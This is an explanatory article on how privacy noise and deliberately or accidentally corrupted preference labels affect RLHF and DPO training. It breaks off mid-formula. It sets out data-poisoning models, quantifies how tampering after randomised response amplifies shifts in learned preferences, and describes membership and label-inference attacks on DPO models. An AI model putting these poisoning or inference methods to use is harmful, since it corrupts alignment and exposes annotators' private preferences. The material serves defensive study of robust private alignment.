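# Privacy noise and corrupted preference labels in offline language-model alignment

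## How do privacy noise and tampering get into preference labels?

Preference labels record which of two answers a person liked better. Developers of language models collect tens of thousands of them and train on them near the end of the process to make a model's answers more helpful and less harmful. The recorded labels can differ from people's actual preferences for two reasons. The collector may deliberately flip some labels at random so that nobody who reads the file can be sure what any one person chose. Some labels may also be false because an annotator was careless or somebody wanted to steer the model. Researchers mostly studied these problems separately until 2025, when a group around Xingyu Zhou at Wayne State University began to analyse them together for the two leading training methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO).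 The group found that false labels do more damage when they enter after the random flipping than before it.

### From a comparison to a trained model

A preference dataset is a list of comparisons, each with four parts: a prompt x, two answers a₀ and a₁, and one bit y, which is 1 if the person comparing the answers preferred a₁ and 0 if they preferred a₀. The texts usually come from public sources or a language model, and only the bit comes from the person. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's summarisation dataset, where the prompts are public Reddit posts, a model wrote the candidate summaries, and annotators picked the better summary in each of about 92,000 pairs. Ordinary users can also supply the preferences. In a widely used dataset from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the preferred answer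 is the one with more votes. In offline alignment, the learner receives the dataset once and cannot ask anyone about new answers.

Theory needs an account of how an honest bit arises. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which assumes that every answer has a hidden numerical reward r(x, a) and that

P(y = 1) = σ(r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number, here the difference between two rewards, into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Even honest labels are therefore noisy, because when the better answer leads by 1, more than a quarter of them favour the worse one. A surprising label does not prove an error. The model also assumes that preferences are transitive (someone who generally prefers a to b and b to c also generally prefers a to c), but *Square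 χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that real preferences are not always transitive.

RLHF uses the labels only to train a reward model, a network that scores any answer. The developer trains it so that its scores make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. The language model is called the policy in this setting and is written π(a | x), the probability of giving answer a to prompt x. A penalty with weight β keeps the policy close to π_ref, the model from which this stage of training started.

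DPO does without the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), started from the fact that the penalised problem has a known solution: the best policy is proportional to π_ref(a | x) · exp(r(x, a)/β). Solve that for the reward and one gets

r(x, a) = β log[π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)] + a term that depends on the prompt alone.

The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. For a comparison with preferred answer a₊ and rejected answer a₋ it is

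−log σ(β log[π(a₊ | x)/π_ref(a₊ | x)] − β log[π(a₋ | x)/π_ref(a₋ | x)]).

Training lowers this loss by making a₊ more probable relative to a₋ than it was under π_ref. A flipped label swaps the two answers and reverses this effect. Jiang and colleagues calculate the size of the reversal. Let v be the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of a₁ relative to a₀ fastest. The gradients for y = 1 and y = 0 point in opposite directions along v and differ by exactly βv. The label therefore affects a training step only along this line, which the text alone determines.

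Researchers judge a learned policy π̂ by its suboptimality gap, J(π†) − J(π̂), where π† is a comparison policy and J(π) is the average true reward of the answers that policy π gives to prompts from the population of interest. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) defines the gap for any comparison policy, including the best possible one. The learner never observes the true rewards, so a policy can fit tampered data very well and still have a large gap.

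### What a label can give away

In an experiment from the same paper, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 1,697 financial scenarios, each with a cautious and a risky answer. In one, somebody has saved $12,500 to invest in green construction. The cautious answer recommends diversified funds, and the risky one recommends speculative start-ups with little financial history. The preference label is sensitive because it indicates the respondent's appetite for risk, which might interest a lender or an insurer, even though neither the prompt nor the answers contain anything private. Labels on politically charged prompts can reveal beliefs or group membership in the same way.

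There is some evidence that a trained model can leak a preference label, but it is uneven. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence from a membership inference attack, in which the attacker has a complete comparison, including which answer won, and tries to tell whether the developer trained on it. The attack's score is how much preference training raised the probability of the preferred answer, minus how much it raised that of the rejected one. On Stack Exchange comparisons, with the model Mistral-7B trained by DPO, the attack reached an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the chance that the attack scores a random training comparison above a random outside one, so 0.5 is guessing. Against the PPO version of the model, the attack reached only 0.52. Against DPO on an easier task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, it reached only 0.56. Feng and colleagues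 attribute this second result to the ease of the task, because the model could tell preferred from rejected answers with over 90 per cent accuracy after a fifth of one pass through the data, and general ability of that kind leaves little trace of particular examples.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about the 0.93. An attack can succeed merely because the texts inside and outside the training set differ in vocabulary or date, so Shi, Xiang and colleagues matched the two groups closely, using the openly published training data of the OLMo 2 models. Attacks on OLMo 2's DPO data then averaged 0.50, which is chance. However, these were general-purpose attacks, and none compares the two answers of a pair against the starting model. General-purpose attacks had done little better in Feng and colleagues' trials, scoring 0.54 to 0.63 for one version of Mistral-7B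 on Stack Exchange. A plain difference between the two groups of texts would also most likely have shown up in the PPO model. The 0.93 is therefore probably genuine, but it comes from a favourable case in which the attacker had access to the starting model and the task was hard.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recover the label itself, rather than membership in the training set, by guessing the preferred answer from the trained model's scores. Anyone can guess some labels because good answers tend to win, so they measured the gain in accuracy over a model with no preference training. They then subtracted the gain that also appeared on comparisons outside the training set. For ordinary DPO, 7 to 10 percentage points remained on each of three datasets. When they randomised the labels before training, at a strong privacy setting, less than one point remained. They describe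 the attack as a simple sanity check, so these results are better read as a sign that leakage exists than as an upper limit on it.

Later work has not resolved this worry. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports Feng and colleagues' attack on DPO models trained on the OpenAssistant conversations, and finds that standard differentially private fine-tuning did not weaken the attack enough. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) argues that leakage also occurs after training, when reward models help to select answers while a system is in use, because each evaluation reveals a little about the judgements behind the scores.

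### Where false labels come from

Most bad labels are probably unintentional. Annotators get tired, misread instructions, or lack the expertise to spot a fluent wrong answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several systematic errors: annotators overrate the helpfulness of long answers and the correctness of confident ones, and their standards drift over the months. It also notes that labels can conflict without anyone making an error. When one user wants detail and another finds the same answer too long, no single reward function underlies their labels.

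Other labels are false because someone falsified them deliberately. A hostile annotator can choose the worse answer every time or only on certain subjects. If the labels come from votes or from the thumbs-up buttons of a public service, a coordinated group can do the same without being hired. Someone with access to the collected file can do more, because they can read all the comparisons before deciding which ones to change. Researchers call this data poisoning. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) also counts simple recording errors as corruption. The learner may be unable to distinguish these errors from sabotage, because a software fault that swaps the two answers on screen produces the same file as a saboteur.

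### Randomised response

Local label differential privacy places the protection before the learner sees anything. (The central version instead trusts the trainer with the raw data and adds noise later.) Each true label y passes through a randomiser R, and the learner receives only the output. The randomiser satisfies ε-local label differential privacy if, for any two labels y and y′ and any set S of possible outputs,

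P[R(y) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[R(y′) ∈ S].

No output is more than e^ε times as likely under one true label as under the other, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

For a single bit the standard randomiser is randomised response, which S. L. Warner proposed in 1965 as a way to get honest answers to embarrassing survey questions. It reports the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). The check against the definition takes two lines:

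1. Any single report has probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) under one true label and 1/(1 + e^ε) under the other, and the ratio of these is exactly e^ε.
2. The only other sets of outputs are the empty set and the full set {0, 1}, whose probabilities are 0 and 1 whatever the true label.

The mechanism flips 38 per cent of labels at ε = 0.5, 27 per cent at ε = 1, 12 per cent at ε = 2, and fewer than 2 per cent at ε = 4. Jiang and colleagues explain the guarantee in betting terms. The output can multiply or divide an observer's prior odds on a person's true preference by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, an observer who began at even odds can reach at most 73 per cent confidence.

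Later processing of a randomised report cannot weaken this protection, as long as nobody goes back to the raw labels. Weng and colleagues use this fact, called the post-processing property, to extend the protection to all later training. The property also covers tampering, so an intruder who rewrites randomised reports can ruin the trained model but learns no more about the true labels than the reports already revealed. However, developers can easily use the raw labels by accident. They commonly fine-tune a model on the preferred answers before starting DPO, and, as Jiang and colleagues observe, that step uses the true label.

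The guarantee has two further limits. First, it covers one label, released once. If an app randomises the same label afresh for every export, the values of ε add up, and a person who answers twenty financial questions with the same caution has given twenty noisy readings of one trait. Second, it doesn't protect the text. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) raises this objection to label-only privacy and aims to protect the prompt, answers and label together. Text can be recovered from a trained model, as Barbero and colleagues showed in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) by extracting large amounts of post-training data from models whose weights are public. Label privacy suits cases like the Reddit summaries, where the text was already public.

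### Three models of corruption

A proof about false labels must include an assumption about what the tamperer can do. The literature contains three main assumptions, and each lets the tamperer do more than the one before.

The mildest form of corruption is random flipping at a known rate. Every label flips independently with the same probability p, below one half, and the learner knows p. This is mathematically the same as randomised response with ε = ln((1 − p)/p), or equivalently p = 1/(1 + e^ε), because the reported labels then have the same distribution for each true label. A known error rate of 10 per cent corresponds to ε of about 2.2. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the two as equivalent, and any theorem about labels under randomised response also applies to labels with random errors at a known rate. In practice, a collector who adds privacy noise has chosen ε and can tell the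 learner its value, whereas nobody tells the learner how often tired annotators make mistakes.

Huber corruption, which takes its name from the statistician Peter Huber, drops the assumption that the learner knows what the errors look like. The label of comparison i comes from the mixture

(1 − α)Gᵢ + αBᵢ,

where Gᵢ is the honest Bradley-Terry distribution for that comparison and Bᵢ is an arbitrary bad one. With probability α, then, the label comes from a source about which the learner knows nothing. Random flipping at rate p is the special case in which α equals p and Bᵢ is the mirror image of Gᵢ. A learner who knows that can correct for it on average. Against an unknown Bᵢ there is nothing definite to correct.

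Under Huber's model, the corrupted labels are chosen at random, whereas under strong corruption an adversary inspects the whole dataset and then sets up to αn of the n labels to any values it likes. With 10,000 labels and α = 1 per cent, Huber corruption corrupts about 100 labels scattered through the dataset. A strong adversary can use its 100 changes on the only 100 comparisons that mention a particular drug, and can skip any that already have the value it wants. The strong model fixes a maximum number of changes, while the number under Huber's model varies a little around αn, but this difference is minor for large datasets. Both models keep α at or below one half, because an adversary that controlled a majority of the labels could make the truth and its opposite impossible to tell apart.

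These models fit some causes of real errors better than others. A few hostile annotators who receive comparisons at random produce something much like Huber corruption, and an intruder with the complete file is close to the strong adversary. Neither model fits shared biases well. If nearly every annotator overrates long answers, the error is in the supposedly honest distribution itself rather than in a small fraction of labels from a separate source, so a guarantee for small α offers little protection against it.

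### Two orders

Noise and tampering can be combined in two ways. Suppose a bank wants to tune an assistant to its customers' preferences in financial advice. An app shows each customer two answers, the customer taps one, and the phone applies randomised response before it sends anything.

In the corruption-first order, which the papers abbreviate CTL (corruption, then local privacy), labels are corrupted before they are randomised. For example, a competitor might pay some customers to tap the riskier answer every time. Their taps go through randomised response like everyone else's, so the phone flips some of them back to the safer answer.

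In the privacy-first order, or LTC, every customer is honest and the phones randomise the labels correctly. An intruder with write access to the database then replaces some of the stored reports, and no noise is added to the replacements.

The two cases differ in whether the false bit goes through the randomiser, whoever did the tampering. If a dishonest customer modifies the app to send a chosen bit directly, that bit skips the noise. For the learner, this is privacy-first corruption, even though the tamperer is an annotator and acted before any report reached the bank.

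Labels in a single pipeline can be corrupted both before and after privacy noise is added, for example by bribed customers who give false answers and then by an intruder who alters the noisy records. Zhou, Wu and colleagues regard this as a practical case in the *Square χPO* paper, and obtain its guarantee by combining the results for corruption before the noise and corruption after it. In every case, the learner receives a list of prompts, answer pairs and preference bits, and nothing in the list shows at which stage a bit became false.

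## Why does it matter whether tampering comes before or after the privacy noise?

A learner that receives randomised labels corrects for the noise as if every label had passed through the randomiser. If an intruder wrote some of the labels afterwards, the correction is wrong for those labels and amplifies their effect. This happens even without a language model, for example when many people compare the same two answers, A and B, and the learner estimates what share of them prefer A.

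### Correcting for the noise

Let s be the true share that prefers A, and let p = 1/(1 + e^ε) be the probability that randomised response flips a label. A report of A can come from a person who prefers A and whose label stayed as it was, or from a person who prefers B and whose label flipped. The expected share of A among the reports is therefore

q = (1 − p)s + p(1 − s) = p + (1 − 2p)s.

At ε = 0.5, p is 37.8 per cent. If nobody prefers A, 37.8 per cent of the reports still read A, and if everybody does, 62.2 per cent do. The noise has squeezed the whole range of possible shares, 100 percentage points wide, into about 24.5 points. To undo this, the learner takes the observed share of A reports, q̂, subtracts p and stretches the result back to full width:

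ŝ = (q̂ − p)/(1 − 2p) = c(ε) · (q̂ − p), where c(ε) = 1/(1 − 2p) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The estimate ŝ is debiased, meaning that it equals s on average, whatever s is. The stretching factor c(ε) is the privacy factor. It is close to 2/ε for small ε and falls towards 1 as ε grows.

| ε | Labels flipped | c(ε) | c(ε)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 20.0 | 401 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 4.08 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 2.16 | 4.68 |
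| 2 | 11.9% | 1.31 | 1.72 |

Stretching also multiplies the chance error in q̂ by c(ε). Chance error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so matching the precision of unrandomised labels takes at least c(ε)² times as many. At ε = 0.1, a survey that would need 1,000 unrandomised labels needs about 400,000 randomised ones. At ε = 0.5, 10,000 randomised labels leave a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 2 percentage points. If all the labels are honest, a collector can always reduce this error by gathering more of them.

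### What 5 per cent of false labels can do

Suppose 70 per cent of people truly prefer A, and an adversary changes 5 per cent of all labels from A to B. Assume the sample is large enough that chance error is negligible.

If corruption comes first, 65 per cent of the labels entering the randomiser are A. At ε = 0.5, the learner receives 53.7 per cent A reports, applies the formula and gets 65 per cent. The estimate is 5 points too low, as it would be at any other ε.

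When the privacy noise comes first and ε = 0.5, the randomiser receives honest labels, and 54.9 per cent of its reports favour A. The intruder then lowers that share to 49.9 per cent. The formula turns this into an estimate of about 49.6 per cent, which implies that a narrow majority prefers B. The estimate is about 59 per cent at ε = 1 and about 63 per cent at ε = 2.

If an adversary changes a fraction α of the labels, the estimate moves by α when the corruption comes first and by c(ε)α when the privacy noise comes first. Here A's share is 20 points above one half, so changing 5 per cent of the labels after the noise reverses the majority once c(ε) exceeds 4, which happens when ε falls below about 0.51. Before the noise, the adversary would have to change more than 20 per cent of the labels at any ε. At ε = 0.1, changing the full 5 per cent after the noise would push the estimate to −30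 per cent, an impossible value that would alert the learner. A careful adversary would stop at 3.5 per cent, which is enough to bring A's estimated share down to zero.

The difference comes from how heavily the formula weights each report. At ε = 0.5 it counts each A report as 2.54 and each B report as −1.54, and ŝ is the average of these values. An honest person who prefers A sends A 62.2 per cent of the time and B otherwise, so their average contribution is 1, the correct value. If someone changes that person's label before the noise, the average contribution drops from 1 to 0. If someone changes an A report to B after the noise, the contribution drops from 2.54 to −1.54, a fall of 4.08, which is c(0.5). Debiasing weights every report heavily because each honest one carries little information, so a report falsified after the noise also gets a large weight.

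These figures assume a strong adversary, who can pick out the A labels. A Huber adversary overwrites a random 5 per cent of the labels with B, including some that are already B. At ε = 0.5, the estimate falls to 66.5 per cent if corruption comes first and to 58.8 per cent if privacy noise comes first. Both errors are smaller than under the strong adversary, but the error is still larger when privacy noise comes first.

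For this task, the order makes no difference if the labels are corrupted at random, because two rounds of random flipping have the same combined effect whichever comes first. If 5 per cent of the labels flip at random in either direction, and the learner does not correct for these flips, the estimate is 68 per cent in both orders. The order does make a large difference here if an adversary pushes the labels towards one answer.

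### Why no estimator escapes

Many methods that are more robust than averaging discard extreme values or give them less weight. One-bit reports have no extreme values to discard, because a false B looks like any other B.

A more general argument rules out every estimator. It is the core of a proof by Zhou and Zhang, in *Locally Private and Robust Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), and it concerns the distance between two possible populations. The general measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For one-bit data it is simply the difference between the two shares that prefer A. The proof combines two facts:

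1. Privacy noise shrinks the distance. The formula for q shows that randomised response turns a gap of g between two populations into a gap of g/c(ε) between their reports. Any other ε-private randomiser shrinks the gap at least as much.
2. An adversary can close a small gap completely. Suppose that the A shares in two sets of labels are q₁ and q₂, with q₁ the larger. If the adversary overwrites a random fraction α of the first set with B and the same fraction of the second with A, the shares become (1 − α)q₁ and (1 − α)q₂ + α. These are equal when q₁ − q₂ = α/(1 − α). Milder versions of the attack close smaller gaps.

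The noise divides the true gap between two populations by c(ε), so an adversary who acts afterwards has only the smaller gap to close. Such an adversary can therefore hide a true gap of up to c(ε) · α/(1 − α), which is 21.5 points when α = 5 per cent and ε = 0.5. For example, if 60.7 per cent of one population and 39.3 per cent of another prefer A, then after randomised response 52.6 and 47.4 per cent of their reports read A. The adversary can move both figures to 50 per cent. The learner then receives the same distribution of data from either population, so however many labels it collects, its estimate will be at least 10.7 points off for one of them.

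An adversary who tampers with labels before the privacy noise is added must contend with the full gap and can hide a gap of at most α/(1 − α), or 5.3 points. The noise makes larger gaps harder to detect but does not eliminate them, so they will still be detectable with enough labels.

When privacy is very strong (ε = 0.1), an adversary who tampers after the noise is added needs to control only 4.8 per cent of the reports to make a population that unanimously prefers A indistinguishable from one that unanimously prefers B.

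Arguments of this kind give lower bounds, which limit how well even the best estimator can do in the worst case. Weng and colleagues write the bounds for estimating a mean from n labels as follows, leaving out constant factors:

- corruption-first: c(ε)/√n + α
- privacy-first: c(ε)/√n + c(ε)α

The first term is the chance error, which more labels can reduce. The second is the bias floor, the error that remains however large n becomes. The debiased average achieves both bounds up to a constant, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

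In the running example at ε = 0.5, with an adversary controlling 5 per cent of the labels, the shift that the adversary causes exceeds the standard error once there are about 100 labels if the tampering follows the noise, or about 1,700 if it comes first. Preference datasets usually have far more labels than that, so collecting more would hardly reduce the error in either order.

### Tampering after the noise

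Statisticians and computer scientists worked out most of this before anyone applied it to language models. In papers from 2004 and 2006, researchers noted that randomised response is easy to manipulate and proposed cryptographic protocols to prevent it. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, showed that the weakness extends beyond randomised response. They had in mind systems like Google's and Apple's, in which people's devices randomise data before sending it.

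Cheu and colleagues compare two attacks that corrupt m of n users. In the first, which corresponds to the corruption-first order, corrupted users lie about their data and then run the randomiser honestly. This skews the result by about m/n. In the second, which corresponds to the privacy-first order, they send whatever messages the adversary chooses. This skews the result by about m/(εn).

Their proof for one-bit data has two steps. They first use an earlier theorem, which shows that running randomised response on a bit and then processing the output, without looking at the true bit again, can imitate any ε-private randomiser. An attack on randomised response therefore yields an equally good attack on any other ε-private protocol in which each person sends a single message without seeing anyone else's. They then construct a simple attack in which the adversary corrupts m users at random and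 has them all report the same value.

They then show that the resulting reports are hard to distinguish from those of an honest population with a different mean. Take 10,000 people who are evenly split between A and B, let the adversary control 500 of them, and set ε = 0.5. The learner cannot reliably tell their reports from those of an honest population in which 64 per cent prefer A. In the units that Cheu and colleagues use, where a label is −1 or +1, any protocol has an error of at least

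c(ε) · (m/2n + √(ln 6/2n))

with probability at least 1/78, either under attack or with no attack at all. In the example this comes to 7 percentage points in the share that prefers A.

A probability of 1/78 is a weak guarantee of harm, and the constants are loose. Cheu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error of the debiased average. In the same example, it is 26 points with 95 per cent confidence. The two bounds differ by a factor of almost four, but they depend on ε, m and n in the same way. Both contain c(ε) exactly and hold for every positive ε, whereas some later results assume ε is at most 1.

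The problem is mildest when people compare two answers and worsens as they privately choose among more. With d options, an adversary who controls m users can skew the estimated distribution by about √d · m/(εn), up to a logarithmic factor, and controlling roughly a share ε/√d of users is enough to prevent any useful estimate. The choice of protocol also matters. The simplest extension of randomised response, in which each person sends one noisy bit per option, allows about √d times more manipulation than the best protocol. Some equally vulnerable protocols are as accurate as any when everyone is honest.

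### Tampering before the noise

The theory is more reassuring when tampering comes before the privacy noise. Li, Berrett and Yu (2022), in *On robustness and local differential privacy*, assume Huber corruption of the raw data, followed by a private randomiser. In their general lower bound, the error is at least as large as the error from privacy alone and at least about as large as the error from corruption alone, but the two are not multiplied. The reason they give is that if two populations are indistinguishable in the raw data, no randomiser can make them distinguishable, so the privacy requirement adds nothing to what the adversary has already hidden.

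Li and colleagues construct methods that match lower bounds of this form, up to constants, for several standard problems. The simplest problem is to decide between two known possibilities, such as whether 70 or 50 per cent of people prefer A. Each person sends a label through randomised response, and the learner debiases the share of A reports and checks whether it is closer to 70 or to 50. If a Huber adversary at α = 5 per cent acts before the noise, the debiased share settles at 66.5 per cent or more in the first case and at 52.5 per cent or less in the second, so the test gives the right answer at any ε, given enough labels. If the same adversary acts after the noise at ε = 0.5, no test can separate the two cases, because the adversary can hide a gap of up to 21.5 points and the cases are only 20 points apart.

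The condition for success is that the distance between the two populations exceeds 2α. If the learner knows α, a small change to the cut-off lowers this threshold to α/(1 − α), which is exactly the largest gap an adversary can hide. The number of labels needed still grows in proportion to 1/ε², so strong privacy still requires many labels.

Li and colleagues also estimate means of numerical data that may contain very large values. They assume that the k-th power of the distance from the mean has a bounded average, so a larger k means that large values are rarer. In the strong-privacy range they study, the smallest achievable squared error is of the order of the larger of

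(nε²)^(−(1 − 1/k)) and α^(2(1 − 1/k)).

The second expression does not contain ε. For bounded data, such as preference labels, k can be arbitrarily large, and as k grows the two expressions approach 1/(nε²) and α². The square roots of these limits match the two terms of the corruption-first bound.

The separation still depends on a suitable method. A standard private estimator, which truncates each number and adds Laplace noise, performs poorly when the unknown mean may lie anywhere in a wide range, so Li and colleagues had to design a new procedure. One-bit labels avoid this difficulty because their range is known in advance.

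### Both orders in one analysis

Cheu and colleagues studied one-bit and other bounded data with tampering of the messages, whereas Li and colleagues studied corruption before the noise and measured average error. Their results were therefore hard to compare directly. Zhou and Zhang analysed both orders under the same assumptions, for bounded data and for data with occasional large values, and proved bounds that hold with any chosen level of confidence. For ε up to 1, the bias floor is of order

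- α^(1 − 1/k) in the corruption-first order
- (α/ε)^(1 − 1/k) in the privacy-first order

where k again describes how rare large values are. The penalty for late tampering is (1/ε)^(1 − 1/k). If only the average square of the data is bounded (k = 2), the penalty is the square root of 1/ε. Bounded data pay the full 1/ε. Preference labels are bounded, so they belong to the case in which the order matters most.

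One algorithm achieves the best possible rates whether tampering comes before or after the noise. For bounded data, it rounds each number at random to one of two values, applies randomised response and averages the debiased reports. It works without being given α or the order. Zhou and Zhang also let the adversary corrupt data both before and after the noise, and the error then has the same rate as when corruption comes only after it. This fits the simple example, where a shift of α before the noise adds little to a shift of c(ε)α after it.

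The simulations used to check the theory set α to 0, 2 or 5 per cent and ε to 0.3, 0.5 or 1, with 300 runs for each setting. The adversary replaced data with the largest value that the learner would accept. The errors levelled off near the theoretical floors. The two orders gave similar errors at ε = 1 and differed more as ε fell. Against a weaker adversary, who only reversed the sign of some data points, the errors kept shrinking as the sample grew. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the simulated data were symmetric around a true mean of zero, so reversing signs could not move the mean.

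The choice of randomiser also matters more when tampering comes after the privacy noise. Zhou and Zhang report that replacing randomised response with Laplace noise adds a factor of log(1/α) in this order, but does no comparable harm when tampering comes first. Laplace noise can be arbitrarily large, so an intruder can insert large false values that an honest device might also have sent. Randomised response limits a false report to one of two values, which makes it about as resistant to late tampering as a local randomiser can be. *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) rejects the Laplace mechanism for robust estimation because a constant that measures its vulnerability is infinite. It also obtains an error bound for strong corruption that is √(ln n) times larger than its bound for a milder form, although the two forms usually give the same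 rates for data without privacy noise.

Zhou and Zhang suggest keeping the privacy protocol secret, because an adversary has to tailor the worst attack to it. For one-bit labels, secrecy probably wouldn't help much, because the attack of Cheu and colleagues only requires the corrupted users to all send the same answer, whatever ε is.

The mean-estimation results carry over to multi-armed bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of K options and receives a noisy reward. Regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Charisopoulos, Esfandiari and Mirrokni (2023), in *Robust and differentially private stochastic linear bandits*, studied a more general version in which rewards depend linearly on features of the options and corruption follows the privacy noise. Their upper bound on regret multiplies the corruption term by 1 + 1/ε. Zhou and Zhang showed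 that the factor 1/ε is unavoidable for K separate options with bounded rewards. Over T rounds, the worst-case regret from corruption is of order Tα/ε when corruption follows the privacy noise and Tα when it precedes it, apart from logarithmic factors. The 2023 bound, applied to this simpler problem, grows with √α, which is larger than α when α is small.

Worst-case regret of this kind requires an adversary who targets particular options. In another simulation, the corruption affected all ten options in the same way, and the learner could still identify the best one when α was small. A false label affects a decision only to the extent that it changes how the options compare, so an adversary who wants to change a model's behaviour would concentrate on corrupting those comparisons.

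Zhou and Zhang also treat an offline version, in which the learner receives a fixed file of N past choices and rewards and must pick one option. The expected shortfall from the best option again has a floor, of order α/ε when the privacy noise comes first and α when the corruption comes first. The rest of the error, which is due to chance, is of order (1/ε)√(b/N), where the best option makes up at least a fraction 1/b of the choices in the file. A file that includes the best option more often therefore reduces the chance error but not the floor. Offline alignment is more complicated because the file holds comparisons instead of rewards and the learner must choose answers to prompts that are not in it. The later bounds for that problem, by Zhou and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues, still have the same extra factor c(ε) on the corruption term when tampering comes after the noise.

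## How do RLHF and DPO become the same estimation problem under linear assumptions?

A preference dataset for a language model usually contains one vote on each of many pairs of answers, and the trained model must also answer prompts that have no comparisons. The learner therefore needs an assumption that links one comparison to another. Zhou and colleagues assume that rewards, or the logarithms of a policy's probabilities, are linear in a fixed set of features, so every label carries information about the same short list of unknown coefficients. RLHF and DPO both must estimate these coefficients, and privacy noise and tampering harm the final policy only through the errors they cause in the estimates.

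### One regression for both methods

Let φ(x, a) be a feature vector, a list of d numbers that describes answer a to prompt x. For RLHF the assumption is

r(x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), θ*⟩,

where the brackets mean that one multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The learner knows φ but not θ*. Every feature vector has length at most 1, and θ* has length at most B. (The theory also makes the entries of θ* sum to zero, to remove a constant that comparisons may be unable to reveal. The example below does not need this.)

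The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so only the difference between the features matters. With u = φ(x, a₁) − φ(x, a₀),

P(y = 1) = σ(⟨θ*, u⟩).

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical model for a yes-or-no outcome that depends on a list of numbers. Suppose we score three answers on two features, caution and detail: a plain answer with features (0, 0), a cautious one with (1, 0) and a detailed one with (0, 1). If θ* = (1, 0.5), then 73 per cent of people prefer the cautious answer to the plain one, and 62 per cent prefer the detailed answer to the plain one.

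In DPO the unknown is a policy. Zhou and colleagues assume that it belongs to the log-linear class

π_θ(a | x) = exp⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩ / Σ exp⟨θ, φ(x, a′)⟩,

where the sum runs over all possible answers a′. Both the starting model π_ref, with parameter θ_ref, and the best policy under the RLHF penalty, with parameter θ_opt, must be in this class. The regression then follows in three steps:

1. The denominator is the same for both answers to a prompt, so log[π_θ(a₁ | x)/π_θ(a₀ | x)] = ⟨θ, u⟩.
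2. DPO's formula for the reward turns this into r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₀) = β⟨θ_opt, u⟩ − β⟨θ_ref, u⟩.
3. The Bradley-Terry formula gives P(y = 1) = σ(⟨β(θ_opt − θ_ref), u⟩).

This is the same regression with β(θ_opt − θ_ref) in place of θ*. When the reward is linear in the same features, the two parameters are equal, because the solution to the penalised problem is θ_opt = θ_ref + θ*/β. RLHF uses the estimate θ̂ as a reward model, while DPO converts the same estimate into the policy with parameter θ_ref + θ̂/β. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that in this setting neither method needs more labels than the other to learn the reward.

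Randomised response and label corruption change the labels y but not u. The learner therefore still knows which pairs people compared, and estimates θ* from the altered labels with a loss that accounts for the noise.

### From parameter error to a worse policy

The simplest RLHF learner is greedy. It computes the average estimated reward Ĵ(π) of each policy and picks the policy π̂ with the highest. Let π* be the policy with the highest true reward. Its lead over π̂ splits into three parts:

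J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle part is never positive, because π̂ maximises Ĵ. Each of the other two parts is the difference between the true and estimated rewards of a single policy. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so neither part can exceed ‖θ̂ − θ*‖₂, the Euclidean length of the error. The suboptimality gap is therefore at most 2‖θ̂ − θ*‖₂.

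Making that length small requires information about every direction in feature space. Zhou and colleagues express this requirement as uniform coverage, which means that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of uuᵀ is at least some ξ > 0. The compared answers must then differ by a mean squared amount of at least ξ along every direction. This condition is demanding for large models. If every u has length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d, which is about 0.0002 for a model with d = 4,096 features.

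Greedy learning can fail badly without uniform coverage. Suppose the starting model in the example gives plain and cautious answers 49.5 per cent of the time each and detailed answers 1 per cent of the time. If both answers in every comparison come from this model, a detailed answer appears in about two of every 100 comparisons. If it happens to win both, the greedy learner will probably conclude that detailed answers are best. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs a problem with four possible answers in which the greedy policy's expected gap stays above 0.1 however many labels it has. A pessimistic learner's gap in the same problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

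### Pessimism

A pessimistic learner measures its uncertainty before it chooses. Let Σ̂ be the average of uuᵀ over the n collected comparisons, and measure an error e by

‖e‖ = √(eᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)e),

where λ is a small positive number and I the identity matrix. Apart from the λ term, this is the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward differences on the collected pairs. An estimator may be accurate in this sense and still know nothing about a feature in which the collected pairs never differ.

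Suppose that θ* lies within a distance Γ of θ̂ with high probability. The learner forms the confidence set of all parameters within that distance and scores each policy by

min over θ in the set of [J(π; θ) − J(π_b; θ)],

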